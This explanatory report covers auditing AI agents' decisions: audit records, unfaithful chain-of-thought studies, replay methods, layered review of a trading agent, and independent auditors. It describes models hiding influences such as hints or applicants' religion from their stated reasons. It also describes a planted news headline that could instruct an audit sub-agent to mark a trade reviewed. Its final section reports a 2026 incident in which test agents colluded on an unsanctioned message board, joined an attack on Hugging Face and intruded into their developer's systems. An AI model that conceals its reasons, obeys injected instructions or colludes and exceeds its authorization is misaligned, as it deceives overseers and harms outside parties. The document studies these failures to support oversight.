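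Nian and colleagues haven't yet measured all five dimensions on one deployed system. For now, they propose that developers publish an Auditability Card, with one question for each dimension and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. According to the example card for Aegis, the tool doesn't record full delegation chains and can't recover missing logs. A buyer could learn a lot from answers like these if someone checks them.

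### Rules that no record format can decide

P-7 is easy to automate because a program only has to compare recipients, hashes and times. *Auditable Agents* covers only structural rules like this one. A rule such as "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer" depends on meaning. An age, a postcode and an illness might identify a person to a neighbor but not to a stranger. Keeping the full email would help a reviewer judge this, but adding fields to the log wouldn't make the check mechanical.

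A company can replace such a rule with a structural one, for example by requiring every email to pass a privacy scan. The log can then prove that each email passed the scan, but not that the scan was right.

Test results can't settle a broad claim about safety either. Zhao and colleagues reran a benchmark of methods for detecting agents with more privileges than they need, using 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. A combination of five security rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, but flagging every configuration scored 0.601. On two of the sources, the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. A buyer who saw only the overall score would miss this, and even a good result wouldn't show that the rules work in a new deployment.

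The records also can't establish what someone intended or understood. The IETF draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz calls for audit records that link a user's intent to the agent's authorization and actions. A log can store the user's typed instruction as useful evidence of intent, but it can't show whether Alvarez read the attachment before approving it or understood who would receive it. Legal responsibility also needs a separate judgment, because an email can violate P-7 without breaking any law or comply with P-7 and still be unlawful.

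## What a record must hold to judge whether a decision was reasonable

An agent can comply with P-7 and still send an email that no sensible person would have sent. A reasonableness review is meant to catch such decisions, and it needs its own test. A decision is reasonable if a careful person in the agent's position could have made it, given the information the agent had or could easily have obtained, the options available, and the time it had to decide. Several choices can pass this test in the same case.

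### Followed rules and good outcomes

Suppose Müller's invoice for 2,800 euros matches the purchase order and is due in 30 days. It is under the 3,000 euro limit, so the agent may approve it alone. That morning the warehouse emailed that half the goods had arrived broken and that Müller had promised a credit note. The agent reads the email and pays the full amount. Company policy contains nothing about damaged goods, so the payment complies. It is still unreasonable, because the agent knew about the damage, could have held the invoice, and would have lost nothing by waiting.

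Suppose the agent pays a 2,500 euro deposit to a supplier that has delivered on time for ten years. The account number hasn't changed, and a credit check that morning found no problems. The next day the supplier files for insolvency and the deposit is lost, but the decision to pay it was still reasonable.

A bad decision can also turn out well. An agent that pays into a changed bank account without checking the change has decided badly even if the new account is genuine. Nobody complains when the money reaches the right account, so a company that reviews only its losses won't find these decisions.

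Rough arithmetic can help a reviewer judge a decision. Suppose one in 50 emails announcing a new bank account is fraudulent, and phoning the supplier costs ten euros of someone's time. Paying a 4,000 euro invoice without a call then risks 4,000 / 50 = 80 euros on average, so the agent should ask someone to call. If the account hasn't changed and the fraud rate is one in 100,000, the average loss is four cents and a call would be a waste. These figures are invented, and a real reviewer will seldom know the fraud rate. But the calculation uses only what someone could have known beforehand, not the eventual outcome.

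Each part of the reasonableness test needs its own evidence. The record has to hold what the agent had read and what it could have looked up, such as the list of tools it had. Without that list, an agent could always be excused for missing something in an email it never opened. For time, the record has to show how long the decision could wait, so for an invoice it needs the due date. The model's speed matters much less.

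### A record of the options

Ordinary logs are weakest at recording the options. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a software layer between a request and its execution. The layer lists the possible ways to fulfill the request, removes those that violate policy, ranks the rest and picks one. It then saves a "decision artifact", which is designed to hold the request, the policy versions, the circumstances at the time, all the candidates, the chosen plan, the reason for each rejection, and the scores behind the choice.

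Chernov compared this artifact with the log of an admission controller, a program that admits or rejects each proposed change to a computer system. The test cases came from Gatekeeper, a public library of admission policies for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. For each record, Chernov asked which of six questions an auditor could answer from that record alone, without rerunning the software or seeing the policies.

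| Audit question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected alternative? | Yes | Yes |
| Did a compliant alternative exist? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor re-derive the choice and check it? | Yes | No |

The log shows why the controller rejected a proposal, because Gatekeeper writes a message for each violation. But the controller receives only one proposal, so its log can't show what else was possible or whether a compliant version existed. Nor can a reviewer re-derive the choice, because the record contains only one proposal and its verdict, with no alternatives to compare.

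The score of six to two therefore mostly reflects the difference between the two designs. Chernov, the paper's only author, built the system and wrote the questions, most of which concern choosing among options. A fairer comparison would have been with another system that chooses among options but keeps an ordinary log.

Chernov considers re-derivation the strongest of the six questions, and it worked for all ten decisions tested. The procedure takes the top-ranked candidate that passed the policy check and compares it with the recorded choice. It doesn't check the recorded scores or policy results themselves, so it would also confirm a foolish decision. If the invoice agent's software had scored "pay now" at 9 and "hold" at 2 despite the broken goods, the procedure would still confirm the choice to pay.

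The choices in the tests were also easy. In the example that Chernov prints in full, the system had to choose between two versions of a program, and policy ruled out one because it could have gained extra privileges. Reasonableness matters most when several permitted options remain, but Chernov didn't evaluate the ranking step that would choose among them.

The prototype's records also lack much of what a reviewer needs to judge whether a decision was reasonable. They hold no snapshot of the circumstances, and they identify the request only by a code, without its details. In Chernov's design those details include the deadline, so a reviewer couldn't tell from the prototype's record how long the decision could have waited.

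When a language-model agent chooses from a fixed menu set by the harness, such as pay, hold or ask a manager, the record can list its options reliably. If the model thinks up the options itself, the list is less reliable because the model wrote it, just as it wrote its reasons.

### Stated reasons and actual reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer. Researchers usually test this by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning includes it.

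In 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or an answer from a stolen key. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer.

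The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. By Young's main measure, their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. With differences this large, a company can't assume that a percentage from one of these studies applies to its own agent.

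Which text the company keeps also matters. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained acknowledgments, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. A log that holds only the agent's final explanation would omit most of these acknowledgments.

Agents get much of their information through tools, and their reasoning seems to be less complete about that information. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and included a sign of the user's leanings. The same text arrived either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the user's leanings, the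 researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to do so.

All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the text came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Gema and colleagues also instructed the models to name the source of each piece of information. This narrowed the gap in unrecorded influence for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often followed the user's message without recording it. An invoice agent also receives its suppliers' emails through a tool, but the gap may be different for payments because the study concerns opinions and the researchers wrote the tool calls themselves.

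In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. They wrote pairs of applications that differed in one attribute and looked for attributes that shifted the decisions but that the models seldom gave as reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for members of majority religions with the same finances. In pairs where the decision flipped, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses.

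In one pair, the model treated an applicant's debt as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, although the figures were identical. A reviewer who read either record alone would probably find the decision and its reasons sensible, and would have to compare the two to see the influence of religion. A lender that must tell a refused applicant the actual reasons could therefore send a convincing letter that omits the factor that changed the decision.

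These effects are small, and the models date from 2025. The paired applications may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't intend, although the researchers used a model to screen for such differences and dropped 42% of the candidate attributes. When they secretly instructed a model to be biased, their method found the bias in 85% of cases, so it probably misses some real biases too.

Written reasoning still has some value. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a paper on which reasoning steps matter to a model's answer, cites earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites evidence that reasoning can be "performative", meaning the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. Approving an invoice that matches its purchase order takes little thought, so the reasons a model gives for routine approvals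 are probably among the least reliable.

### Testing a reason by changing the input

An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the input and running the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this method in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. When the software renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused the error.

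One model invented a file name for a tool call because of an instruction to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, it reported that the file was missing. A reviewer who saw only the tool call would blame the model, though much of the fault lay with whoever wrote the instruction.

The same method would work for invoices. Suppose the agent paid into Müller's new bank account and gave the matching purchase order as its reason. The auditor could delete the word "urgent" from the email about the new account and rerun the decision 30 times. If approvals fell from 28 of 30 to 5 of 30, the urgency mattered, even though the agent didn't give it as a reason. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, at one or two dollars.

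To let an auditor test a decision by rerunning the model, the record must hold the agent's complete input, not just hashes of it. This includes the agent's standing instructions and every tool result. The record must also hold the exact model version and settings. The provider must still offer that version, and the auditor needs simulated tools so that testing a payment decision doesn't send the money again. The results show how the model tends to behave, which is strong evidence about a particular payment but not proof of what caused it.

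Asking the agent to explain itself is a poor substitute for a record. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to the input would affect their own behavior and each other's. Each model predicted its own behavior no better than the other model did, so the study found no sign of special self-knowledge. Larger models may be different. Three tools that read a model's internal activity also failed to improve predictions.

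A reviewer doesn't always need the agent's true reasons. Paying in full for broken goods, for example, is unreasonable whatever led the agent to do it. The true reasons matter when the company wants to prevent a repeat, or when a decision looks acceptable but may rest on something improper, such as an applicant's religion.

### Agreement among reviewers

Even with a complete record, reviewers don't always agree on whether a decision was reasonable. The best figures on reviewer agreement come from a somewhat easier task, checking whether a paper matches the work behind it. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied 135 attempts by AI agents to do research and write a paper about it. A model judge, GPT-6-Astra, checked each paper against the agent's code, logs and results. A second model judge, Claude Opus 5.5, graded 30 of the attempts again. Separately, two people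 checked whether individual numbers in the papers came from the right experiment.

| Reviewers | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra, four times | 135 papers | All four verdicts matched on 90% of criteria |
| GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 papers | 82% of criteria, and 22 of 30 overall verdicts |
| Two people | 48 numbers | 45 numbers, or 41 before one person corrected four labels |
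| One person, twice | 20 numbers | 15 numbers |

The two models agreed on the research integrity criteria 81% of the time. This is only modestly more than the rate expected by chance, which the study's correction implies was about 70% because both models passed most criteria. Claude was also more lenient, passing 12 of the 30 papers while GPT-6-Astra passed 6. Alfaqeeh and colleagues didn't determine which judge was right when the two disagreed, and the judges ran in different software with different access to files.

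Model reviewers can also accept evidence that only looks right. The human annotators found 53 unsupported numbers, 47 of which were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted 19 of those 47. An invoice reviewer could make the same mistake by accepting a genuine credit check for the wrong supplier.

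All these questions have factual answers. Whether a careful person would have phoned Müller is partly a matter of opinion, so reviewers will probably agree less often on reasonableness.

Letting a model judge gather more evidence can improve its judgments. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge confined to a fixed record can't see what the record lacks. It describes judges that rerun code, query databases or search the web before they decide, though the benefits vary between benchmarks. In a reasonableness review, such searches risk introducing hindsight. A judge that looks up the insolvent supplier today will learn about the insolvency, which the agent couldn't have known about when it paid the deposit.

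### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A reviewer who knows about the insolvency may see a warning in the supplier's request for a deposit, although nobody saw one at the time. An AI model acting as a reviewer could make the same error if its input includes the outcome.

If the record shows when each piece of information reached the agent, someone other than the reviewer can prepare a copy that stops at the moment of the decision and leaves out the later complaint or the bank's fraud warning. The reviewer should write down a verdict before learning the outcome. The cases under review should include decisions that turned out well, because if every case is a loss, the reviewer can infer the outcome.

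A company can measure hindsight bias among its own reviewers by giving two groups the same shortened record and telling only one group that the money was lost. With enough reviewers in each group, the difference between the informed group's rate of criticism and the other group's is a fair estimate of the bias.

### Poor review or a vague standard

Even without hindsight, two careful reviewers may disagree because they mean different things by the same word. Young's study used two methods to decide whether a model's reasoning had acknowledged a hint. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, the method that accepted phrases such as "the professor believes" found acknowledgments in 97.3% of cases, while the method that asked a model whether the reasoning depended on the hint found them in 53.9%. The results could differ in this way even if both methods worked as intended.

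Repeating some reviews helps to separate the two problems. If a reviewer gives different verdicts on the same record a month apart, the review is unreliable. If each reviewer is consistent but they disagree with each other, they are probably using different standards, or one of them is consistently wrong. The two model judges in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study look more like the second case, because each agreed with itself on at least 93% of criteria on papers it graded more than once. The four labels that the human annotator corrected were errors of review because they broke the study's written rules, but without those rules they would have looked like differences of opinion.

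Good reviewers can disagree about whether a decision was reasonable because the word is vague. Suppose a wholesaler's electricity bill of 3,100 euros is due tonight, its cold store will lose power if the bill isn't paid, and no manager answers the phone. The agent pays, although its limit is 3,000 euros. One reviewer thinks this was sensible, while another thinks an agent should never exceed its limit, whatever the consequences. Both have read the record correctly, but the company never decided whether an emergency can justify breaking the rule.

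It helps if reviewers answer narrower questions before giving a verdict: what the agent knew, what else it could have done, how long it could have waited, and what each option was likely to cost. If they disagree about what the agent knew, someone should go back to the record. If they agree on all four answers but reach different verdicts, further study of the record won't settle the disagreement. The company has to choose a standard and put it in the next version of its policy, and it shouldn't apply that standard to decisions the agent made before it existed.

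## A layered review of trading agents' decisions

No firm can have two reviewers discuss at length every order an agent places on a stock exchange. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on trading agents and proposes a way to divide the review work. Ordinary software collects and checks the records, a second AI agent sorts the cases and drafts findings, and a person signs off on the findings. The design covers only review after the fact, so it leaves out limits and kill switches that block an order beforehand.

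### The record of one order

Ren and colleagues follow a fictional trade in shares of Nvidia, whose ticker symbol is NVDA. On Day 1 an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", reaches the agent's news feed, and the agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It orders 2,000 shares on Day 3 and 1,000 more on Day 5. On Day 9 a loss prompts a review. The sample record for the Day 5 order looks like this:

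| Field | Content | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The headline, its feed and its arrival on Day 1; share prices up to Day 5 | Internal record, confirmed outside the firm |
| Retrieved context | The stored belief, written on Day 1 | Internal record |
| Configuration | Model, version, prompt template and sampling settings | Internal record |
| Rationale | "Upgrade signals upside", at 90% confidence | The agent's own account |
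| Intent and authorization | Buy 1,000 shares; mandate check passed against a 3,000-share limit; desk head approved | Internal record |
| Fill | 800 of the 1,000 shares bought | The broker's confirmation |
| Replay | Same action in most reruns on identical inputs | A repeat of the decision |

Links between the entries mark the belief as derived from the headline and the order as using the belief. A reviewer can follow these links back from the loss to the headline, then forward to every order that relied on it. That search finds the Day 3 and Day 5 orders and leaves out an unrelated bond trade on Day 4. Each link also has a label showing whether the software observed it, the agent declared it or someone inferred it.

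The rationale is the only part of the record that relies on the agent's own account. An outside auditor would still have to trust the firm for the internal records. Ren and colleagues don't choose a method of sealing those records, so the auditor would also want checkpoints held outside the firm. The record has no fields for the options the agent rejected or the tools it could have used to check the headline, so it suits a compliance review better than a reasonableness review.

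Existing systems record much less. Ren and colleagues looked for five elements in each study they classified: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link from order to intent, the model's version and configuration, and human intervention. The most any study recorded was three. One person did the coding, often from summaries, so this count is provisional. The law doesn't clearly require these records either. American broker-dealers must keep electronic records on write-once storage or with an audit trail that can recreate changed records, but this rule covers the firm's books, not an agent's internal trace.

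### Software, sub-agent and human

The evidence layer is ordinary software that stores the decision records, replays decisions, and reconciles the agent's positions with the broker's. In the example, the agent's memory records 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800, because the Day 5 order was only partly filled. If the agent later sold all 3,000, it would sell 200 shares that the firm doesn't have. Finding the discrepancy takes one subtraction, which any auditor can repeat, so there is no reason to use a language model for it.

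The audit sub-agent reads this layer to carry out periodic audits, review incidents and prepare material for a supervisor's examination. For each task, it sorts cases, reconstructs timelines and drafts findings. It must cite the records behind each finding and state how strong they are. For the Day 5 order, it could usefully report that the order relied on a belief from a headline missing from the source feed, citing the belief, the order and the feed's archive.

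Ren and colleagues give the sub-agent read-only access so that it can't alter the records or the trading agent. This guards against mistakes and manipulation, because the records contain text from outside the firm. A false headline could include an instruction to mark the trade as reviewed, and a sub-agent with write access might follow it and change the evidence. Read-only access limits the damage to a bad draft, but that draft could leave out the trade, and then no human might ever look at it.

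The sub-agent also has to use a different model family from the trading agent, because two copies of one model are likely to miss the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for this. If the agent and its auditor each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, then:

`chance that both miss it = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)`

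Suppose each misses 20% of faults. If their misses are uncorrelated, 4% of faults get past both. That share rises to 12% at a correlation of 0.5 and 20% at a correlation of 1, where the auditor catches nothing new. Extra auditors of the same kind help little. By a related formula, n auditors are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than two.

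Using a different model family should lower the correlation, but probably not to zero. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine model judges from seven families were worth only about two independent votes. Models from different companies may also share tools and filters. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) proposes several audit agents instead of one, combining different models with fixed rules. The rules probably add more independence than another model would, since a headline can't change the result of a program that compares two share counts.

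An auditor's independence depends on more than its model family. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade audits from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology it shares with the audited system, and how well the evidence resists tampering. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. A 2 for control requires a separate organization, so Ren and colleagues' design can get at most 1 overall when a firm runs it internally. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, a typical internal audit with a same-family second agent finds only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They calculated that figure from assumed values, such as a 60% chance that the internal team reports what it finds, rather than measuring it.

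A person in internal audit or a supervisor makes the final decision. People tend to accept a machine's conclusion, so Ren and colleagues want the sub-agent to direct the signer to the cited records instead of its own summary. Two findings support checking those records. In one study that Ren and colleagues review, models monitoring trading agents did worse once the researchers removed names that revealed each agent's role. On a separate benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. A sub-agent's timeline may therefore describe events accurately but misidentify the step where the problem began.

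### The Nvidia trade at three levels

Ren and colleagues don't divide their review into integrity, compliance and reasonableness, but a firm could use their records for all three.

| | Integrity | Compliance | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Are the records genuine, unaltered and complete? | Did the order meet the mandate and approval rules? | Could a careful trader have placed it on Day 5? |
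| Evidence | Hashes, outside checkpoints, broker's statement, feed's archive | Mandate in force, earlier orders, approval log | Inputs up to Day 5, available tools, options, urgency |
| Reviewer | Software, with an auditor for mismatches | A rules program, with a compliance officer for exceptions | An experienced trader outside the desk, using the sub-agent's draft |
| Verdicts | Verified, failed or incomplete | Complied, violated or undecidable | Reasonable, unreasonable, undecidable or disputed |
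| If it fails | Higher reviews can't use the affected records | The violation stands, however sensible the trade | The firm changes the agent or its policy |

At the integrity level, suppose the hashes match a checkpoint held outside the firm and the broker confirms that 800 shares were bought. The agent's own share count is wrong, so later reviewers should use the broker's. The log correctly shows the headline the agent received, but the feed's archive doesn't contain it. The record is therefore genuine even though the input was false, and the verdict is "verified", with both problems noted.

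Suppose someone deleted the headline from the log after the loss. The compliance review could still go ahead, because the share limit and the approval don't depend on the headline. The reasonableness review would have to stop, because nobody could tell what the agent had read. An integrity failure should block only the conclusions that rely on the damaged record, unless the reviewer can't tell how far the damage goes.

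To check compliance, the rules program adds 2,000 and 1,000 and gets 3,000, exactly the limit. It should count the shares ordered, because on Day 5 nobody could know that only 800 would be bought. The desk head approved the order, so the trade complied. If the approval log had been complete but hadn't shown this approval, the verdict would have been "violated", and if the log had been lost, it would have been "undecidable", as with the emails under P-7. A reasonableness review couldn't cancel a violation, though it might help the firm decide what to fix. After an undecidable verdict, the trader reviewing the order would have to state that it may have been unauthorized.

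In the reasonableness review, reviewers then examine a trade that broke no rule. On Day 3 the agent relied on a fresh headline from a normal source, which some traders would defend. By Day 5 it had gone four days without confirming the upgrade, yet it raised its order total by half. The second order looks unreasonable if the agent had a tool for searching other news; otherwise, most of the fault lies with whoever built the agent. The desk head, who approved the order, had the same chance to check.

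The reviewer should also compare the agent's stated confidence with its track record. In Ren and colleagues' example, the agent's past calls at 90% confidence were right only 60% of the time. For an even-money bet, the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for sizing bets, would stake 80% of the available money at a 90% chance of winning, but only 20% at a 60% chance. An agent that sized its orders from its stated confidence could therefore bet four times as much as it should. The reviewer can fault the Day 5 order for this only if the track record was available by then, and should not count the Day 9 loss.

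### What a matching replay proves

"Replay" can mean two procedures. In deterministic replay, the software runs the agent's code again but supplies the stored answers from the model and tools. In a rerun, the software calls the model again with the same inputs and checks whether the decision repeats.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which uses the first procedure. ActiveGraph stores each model response under a hash of the whole request, including the instructions, messages, model name and tool definitions, and each tool result under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. During replay, a request with a matching hash gets the stored response. A strict mode compares the new events with the old ones and stops at the first difference. In a permissive mode, a request with an edited prompt gets a fresh answer from the model.

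The agent's code also has to behave the same way each time it runs, so it must take recorded times and random values from the log or the runtime instead of reading the clock or generating random values directly. Nakajima ran a demonstration with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, all answered from stored responses. Repeated runs gave identical logs of 671 events.

Replaying the Day 5 order takes the same complete input, tool results, model version and settings as testing a stated reason. A firm would also have to store:

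- every model response, with any errors and retries
- the tool definitions and the arguments of each tool call
- the code and policy versions, and any times or random values the code used
- the agent's memory and positions just before the decision

The log has to store the settings that were sent to the provider. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, found that the logs for Anthropic's models recorded a temperature of zero, the setting that minimizes randomness, when the requests had contained no temperature. The test software also replaced any answer it couldn't read with a default decision, without marking the replacement. An auditor would have assumed that the temperature had been set to zero and that the model had made the default decisions.

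A successful deterministic replay shows that the stored data are enough to reproduce the run, but not that the model would make the same choice again, because the model doesn't run during the replay. Product labels may obscure this difference. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder, NovaFabric, has five replay modes, three of which run nothing. Its "exact" mode only reports whether a run meets the conditions for exact replay, and its "semantic" mode compares the wording of stored responses, not their meaning.

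Rerunning cases tests the model itself. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented cases about suspicious transactions and faulty data. Excluding invalid records left 570 of the 600 runs. Decisions agreed across runs at rates of 95.1% for Terra and 94.2% for Sonnet, but the full sequences of tool calls, including inputs and results, agreed at rates of only 51.5% and 45.0%.

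In one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision in all three runs. But in the first run it worded a search differently and found no history, while the searches in the other two runs found an entry covering 50 earlier cases. An auditor who compared only decisions, or only tool names, would have missed the difference.

The number of reruns affects the result too. If an agent chooses one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three reruns have a 73% chance of all matching, while eight have only a 43% chance. An entry such as "same action in most reruns" should therefore include the number of reruns and the number that matched.

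(Ren and colleagues cite an earlier version of *Replayable Financial Agents*, with more than 4,700 runs and accuracy of 20% to 42% for small models. The revised version uses 2,957 runs, drops one of the three tasks because of inconsistent totals and labels, and doesn't give those accuracy figures.)

Agents can also repeat bad decisions reliably. Khatchadourian tested two model-based systems three times on each of 108 invented banking situations, asking them to allow a proposed action, block it or send it for review. One system repeated its verdict 98.7% of the time but matched the written rule in only 54.5% of its answers. In 46 of the 105 situations with three usable answers, it was wrong all three times. The other system repeated its verdict 93.1% of the time and matched the rule in 82.6% of its answers.

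Comparing runs can also miss deleted tool calls. In another test, Khatchadourian removed the first tool call from all 48 records, and the repeated runs still agreed perfectly because each record was missing the same thing. Comparing the records with a separate list of completed calls exposed every deletion.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) draws the same distinction for agents trained by trial and error on simple control tasks. Every hash chain in the study passed verification, and every recorded step replayed exactly. The paper presents these results only as evidence about the records, not about the quality of the agents' choices. In the Nvidia example, an agent that trusts every headline might buy the shares on every rerun. It would be more useful to rerun the decision without the headline and check whether the agent still buys.

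### How much a sample misses

Software can check the hashes and limits of every trade, so a firm doesn't need to sample trades for the first two levels. In *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) propose a design that makes these checks easier. The agent can only propose a trade, and a separate rules program checks the proposal and issues a single-use permission for that exact trade. Because fixed rules give the same answer each time, an auditor can reproduce every ruling. Gong and colleagues note that recording every proposal reduces the need for sampling, but an independent reviewer must still test whether any trades bypassed the system.

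A reasonableness review takes a person's time. Suppose a firm's agents make 10,000 trades a month, 20 of them unreasonable, and people review 100 chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the 20 is:

`1 − (1 − 100 / 10,000)^20 ≈ 18%`

If reviewers recognize a bad trade only half the time, their chance of finding one falls to about 10%. Even with perfect reviewers, the firm would have to review about 1,400 trades for a 95% chance of finding one. If all 100 sampled trades look fine, up to about 3% of the month's trades, or 300, could still be unreasonable at the usual 95% confidence level.

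Sorting can help a lot. Suppose the sub-agent flags 80% of the unreasonable trades and 5% of the others. It would then flag 16 of the 20 unreasonable trades and 499 others, 515 in all. If people review 100 of these at random, they see about three unreasonable trades on average and have a 97% chance of seeing at least one. The 80% and 5% rates are invented, and a firm would have to measure its own, because model judges can be unreliable.

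The review will probably miss the four bad trades that the sub-agent didn't flag, because a random sample of 20 unflagged trades has less than a 1% chance of including one of them. The firm could instead add 50 test records with known bad decisions and count how many the sub-agent flags, as long as the sub-agent can't recognize them as tests. Checking only trades that lost money would work poorly, because in one attack study that Ren and colleagues review, the median loss from a successful attack on a trading agent was zero.

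### Other proposals for review in levels

"Level" and "tier" have several meanings in this literature. *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, has four tiers of logging and explanation. A firm chooses a tier based on the stakes and risks of its use case, so a high-stakes agent gets more thorough records.

In *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) use three tiers of human review based on an action's impact. For an agent that helps a bank's security team, refreshing a threat database is tier 1, saving an analyst's correction to the agent's memory is tier 2, and installing an upgrade that claims new permissions is tier 3. The tiers determine how much human attention an action gets, much of it before the action takes effect.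 A decision could pass the highest tier and still need all three kinds of review later.

Gong and colleagues divide the work among the "three lines" familiar in banking. Management runs the controls, risk and compliance staff monitor them, and internal audit checks both. All three lines can address the same question. For example, management enforces a trading limit, compliance monitors it, and internal audit tests it.

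The five dimensions from Nian and colleagues come closer to the first two levels, since they include evidence integrity and whether a record is enough to settle a policy question. None of the five covers whether the decision was sensible. None of these proposals sets out integrity, compliance and reasonableness as three successive levels.

Mökander and colleagues' three-layer approach differs from this sequence of reviews, though the two are easy to confuse. Its governance audits examine the company that develops a language model, its model audits examine the model itself, and its application audits examine products built on the model. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that layers of this kind separate what auditors examine. For the Nvidia trade, a governance audit might look at how the model's developer manages risk, and a model audit might look at whether the model is overconfident. The trading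 agent is a product built on the model, so all three reviews of its Day 5 order would take place in the application layer.

Few of these designs have much evidence behind them:

| Proposal | What its levels or grades separate | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Collecting evidence, drafting and signing off | None; two proposed |
| Gong and colleagues | Who is responsible for a control | 48 invented cases for the rules program, without a live model |
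| Ghanem and Al-Bander | How independent an audit is | Calculations from assumed values |
| Nian and colleagues | What a record must support | Separate tools, but not all five dimensions on one deployed system |
| Fatouros and colleagues | How much human review an action needs | Planned but not run |

Gong and colleagues' rules program blocked all 36 unauthorized actions in its tests and allowed all eight valid ones. An agent with the rules only in its prompt let 20 of the 36 through. This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but the program would also have allowed the Nvidia order, because the order was within the limit and had the desk head's approval.

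Ren and colleagues propose two tests of their design. In the first, the sub-agent would compare the reasons that agents publish in a live trading contest with their trades on a public blockchain. In the second, researchers would plant faults in simulated trading and count how many of the affected decisions the sub-agent finds. The first test includes a comparison with the evidence layer alone. The second should too, because the firm does not need the sub-agent if ordinary software finds the same faults.

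## How records were used to investigate agent incidents in 2026

Few of these review designs have been tested in practice, but in several incidents during 2026, investigators had to use ordinary logs to work out what agents had done. In each of the three cases below, the organization that ran the agents also kept the main records.

### METR's access to OpenAI's records

In July 2026 OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They report their findings in *Brief independent investigation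 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and to seven questions about the agents' behavior. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but they couldn't search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

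A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The investigators acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The terms are more reason to question whether the report is complete than whether it is accurate.

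### Checking one record against another

The investigators worked from a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from transcripts that each contained one agent's actions and written reasoning.

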